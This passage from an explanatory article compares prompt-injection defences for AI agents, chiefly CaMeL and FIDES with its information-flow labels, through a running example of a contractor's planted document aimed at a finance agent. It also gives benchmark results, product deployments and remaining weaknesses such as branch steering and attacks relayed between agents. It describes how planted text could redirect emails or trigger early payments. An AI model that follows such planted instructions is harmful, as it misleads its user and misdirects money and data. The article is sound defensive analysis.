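1. The planning model receives Priya's request and a description of the tools, but none of the company's documents. It writes a short program that searches for the terms, extracts the number of days and the contact's address, updates the record and sends the email.
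2. Ordinary software runs the program. The search returns the signed contract and the contractor's document, which the software stores without showing them to the planning model.
3. The reading model extracts the number of days and the address. The contractor's text can influence both answers, but this model can't open a file or send anything.
4. The software keeps track of where each value came from. Before it updates the record or sends the email, it checks the values against the company's rules, and either goes ahead, refuses or asks Priya.

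The contractor can't obtain the rival quotations this way, because the program contains no step that opens them and the planted text can't add one. But the contractor's text might lead the reading model to return the contractor's own address for the email. Willison's original design had no defence against this, and CaMeL's fourth step adds one. A rule could allow emails only to addresses the company already trusts, unless Priya approves.

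If a rule requires payment terms to come only from signed contracts, the software will reject a figure that might have come from the contractor's document. Without that rule, it may enter 10 days in the payment record.

The guarantee holds only if Priya's request, the planning model and the tools are all trustworthy, and someone writes and maintains suitable rules. CaMeL's designers acknowledged the work these rules require and wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved. Willison called CaMeL the first such defence he had seen that offered strong guarantees, but the need for rules made him "deeply nervous" because he still finds cloud permissions difficult after two decades of working on application security.

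### What CaMeL costs

Other researchers have since rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With the SecureClaw defence, it completed 59. In *DefenseComposer*, CaMeL completed 30.0% of ordinary tasks and used 4.86 times as many tokens as the baseline.

It is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, and put CaMeL's delay at roughly 10 to 100 times that of an undefended agent. Priya might accept that wait for a monthly report, but probably not for a question about payment terms.

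*CapLite* (2026) reports that 20 of 13,935 attacks on 15 small models succeeded against CaMeL. The paper's own defence, also called CapLite, allowed none. With it, the models completed about as many tasks as with CaMeL and used less than a fifth of the tokens. With three less strict defences, the task completion rate under attack was 5.9 to 11.6 percentage points higher than with CapLite, but each let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

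Better models reduce the loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These figures understate the loss because CaMeL ran without any security rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching the rules on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

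Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested attacks, using a version of AgentDojo they had adapted for groups of agents, with 949 attacked cases per model. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded without CaMeL. Without it, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases and never against GPT-5.5.

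For a company using GPT-5.5, CaMeL would have prevented no harm that this test could detect. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero result as immunity, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test. CaMeL would give the company protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, but more work would go unfinished now.

The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the same weakness. One agent treated outside text as data, then included it in an instruction to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that almost any group of agents can fail in this way if at least one uses a tool that returns untrusted data, even when CaMeL protects each agent separately. Their successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately.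 It stopped all the attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels data and uses the labels to decide which actions an agent may take. It gives each item an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the list of people allowed to read it.

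When the agent combines items *x* and *y*, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either item is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the signed contract is trusted, and Priya, her manager and the company's lawyers may read it. The contractor's document is untrusted, and Priya, her manager and the contractor may read it. Anything the agent writes after reading both is untrusted, and only Priya and her manager may read it.

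Before each tool call, software outside the model can then apply two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a payment record, only if the decision and the values it uses are trusted.
- The agent may send data *d* to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*).

Once the agent has read the contractor's document, the first rule stops it from changing payment records. The second stops it from sending the contractor anything based on the contract. The agent can still answer Priya, because Costa and colleagues don't count a reply to the user as a consequential action.

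Used alone, these labels have the same drawback as Biba's low-water-mark policy, because one untrusted document restricts the agent for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or have a second model, which has no tools, extract something from it. It can also read the text itself, but the restrictions then apply. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, whose planning model has to write the whole program before any documents are retrieved.

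The second model's answer can be limited to a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among *k* options carries log₂ *k* bits, so neither can contain planted instructions. A company might decide to let so little untrusted information influence an action, but the answer can still be wrong, and one false "yes" could release a payment.

### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that shows the model everything. They ran both with and without the rules. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

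| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent without rules and 21 against FIDES without rules. With the rules on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The rules therefore provide the guarantee against attacks, and hiding the text mainly helps the agent complete more work under them. Averaged over the four kinds of work, the completion rate was 84% for the unprotected agent, 50% for FIDES with rules and 42% for the basic agent with rules.

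Switching from GPT-4o to OpenAI's stronger o1 model recovered some of the loss, raising the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed under the rules from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so the table probably overstates how much FIDES would reduce task completion today.

The comparison may also be unfair to FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that companies make someone approve each consequential action an unprotected agent takes. An agent with labels needs approval only when an action breaks a rule, so the researchers measured the share of tasks each agent could finish without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and a successor called Prudentia 59.1%. Prudentia gives its model the rules in advance, so the model can take them into account when planning.

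No attack succeeded in the tests of FIDES and Prudentia, partly because of an assumption that human reviewers stop every harmful action sent to them. Evidence on human approval contradicts this assumption. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most testers let a dangerous command through. Reviewers might be more alert if they received fewer requests, but nobody has tested this with either system.

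Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, such as an email containing ten tasks, instead of approving each task. This would be risky for Priya, because most of the contractor's document is ordinary and she might approve it without noticing the part addressed to the agent. The agent would then treat the planted text as trusted.

### Use in products

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers building their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental. FIDES can block an action that breaks a rule or ask a person to approve it, and it records each decision for audit. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. That support is also experimental and so far covers only some tools. Neither announcement covers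 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak and ReLeak.

Google has used part of CaMeL's approach in its Chrome browser. Before Chrome's agent acts, a second model checks whether the action serves the user's goal. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that this model sees only a description of the proposed action, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. But the check still relies on a model's judgement and lacks CaMeL's guarantee. Chrome adds firmer limits, such as stopping the agent from opening web addresses the model has made up, since these could carry private data. It also uses marking, training, a classifier and user confirmation, much as Microsoft does.

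### What the guarantees leave out

Neither guarantee covers **false answers**. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the second model return an empty summary. With either CaMeL or FIDES, Priya could still receive the false answer that the terms are 10 days.

Researchers' counts of successful attacks can leave out those that change only what an agent writes. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the rules on. Costa and colleagues checked such cases by hand and removed all three. Some of the cases they removed across their tests involved actions that the software had blocked. Others had changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking anything. Excluding these text changes makes sense in a test of whether an attacker can take control of an agent, but a finance department would want to know about them.

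A system that enforces its labels correctly can still fail if the labels are wrong. In their AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company can't do this because it doesn't know which fields attackers will use next. The result of zero successful attacks therefore shows that the software enforced its labels, but not how well a company would assign them.

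Some published defaults would mislabel the contractor's document as trusted. Costa and colleagues treat search results from a corporate database as trusted. Microsoft's work with GitHub treats files from private repositories as trusted, and Agent Framework treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If Priya's company labelled its shared drive as trusted, the planted text would be treated as the company's own, and the rule on consequential actions would allow the agent to change the payment record.

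Costa and colleagues describe a more precise integrity label, which lists everyone who could have written an item. When the agent combines two items, the lists combine as well:

writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

The contractor's name would then stay attached to anything based on the document, provided the system had recorded the real author.

Badly written rules can allow the wrong action. Suppose the company lets its agent email anyone in the supplier directory, and the contractor is listed there. In the CaMeL example, the planted text could then redirect Priya's confirmation to the contractor without breaking a rule.

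The software that tracks the labels can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could leave a value marked as safe when it depended on secret data, and that repeated attempts at a task could leak information through a part of the program that the labels didn't cover. FIDES doesn't account for what an observer could infer from the order of an agent's actions, because Costa and colleagues judged that a stricter guarantee would block too much.

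Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL, with a computer-checked proof that labels follow data through every program written in the system's language. In the AgentDojo banking tests, attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without its rules. The proof removes a source of error in the tracking, but a company still has to choose the labels and write the rules.

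**Tasks that depend on a document's contents** are the hardest to protect. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because following the file's instructions would let untrusted text control what happens to the money. Costa and colleagues classed 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, but only 5% of the office tasks. The share of tasks blocked will therefore vary with the work a company gives its agents.

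CaMeL's program can include several branches written in advance, but planted text may then influence which one runs. If Priya asks the agent to pay immediately when the terms are under 30 days and to wait otherwise, a false figure of 10 days triggers an early payment without adding any step to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen.

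A later defence, COBRA, also sets limits in advance on what each branch may do. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks across four benchmarks, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). For Priya's payment, these limits could fix the payee and cap the amount. They couldn't verify that the payment terms were 10 days, so the program would need to take that figure from the signed contract alone.
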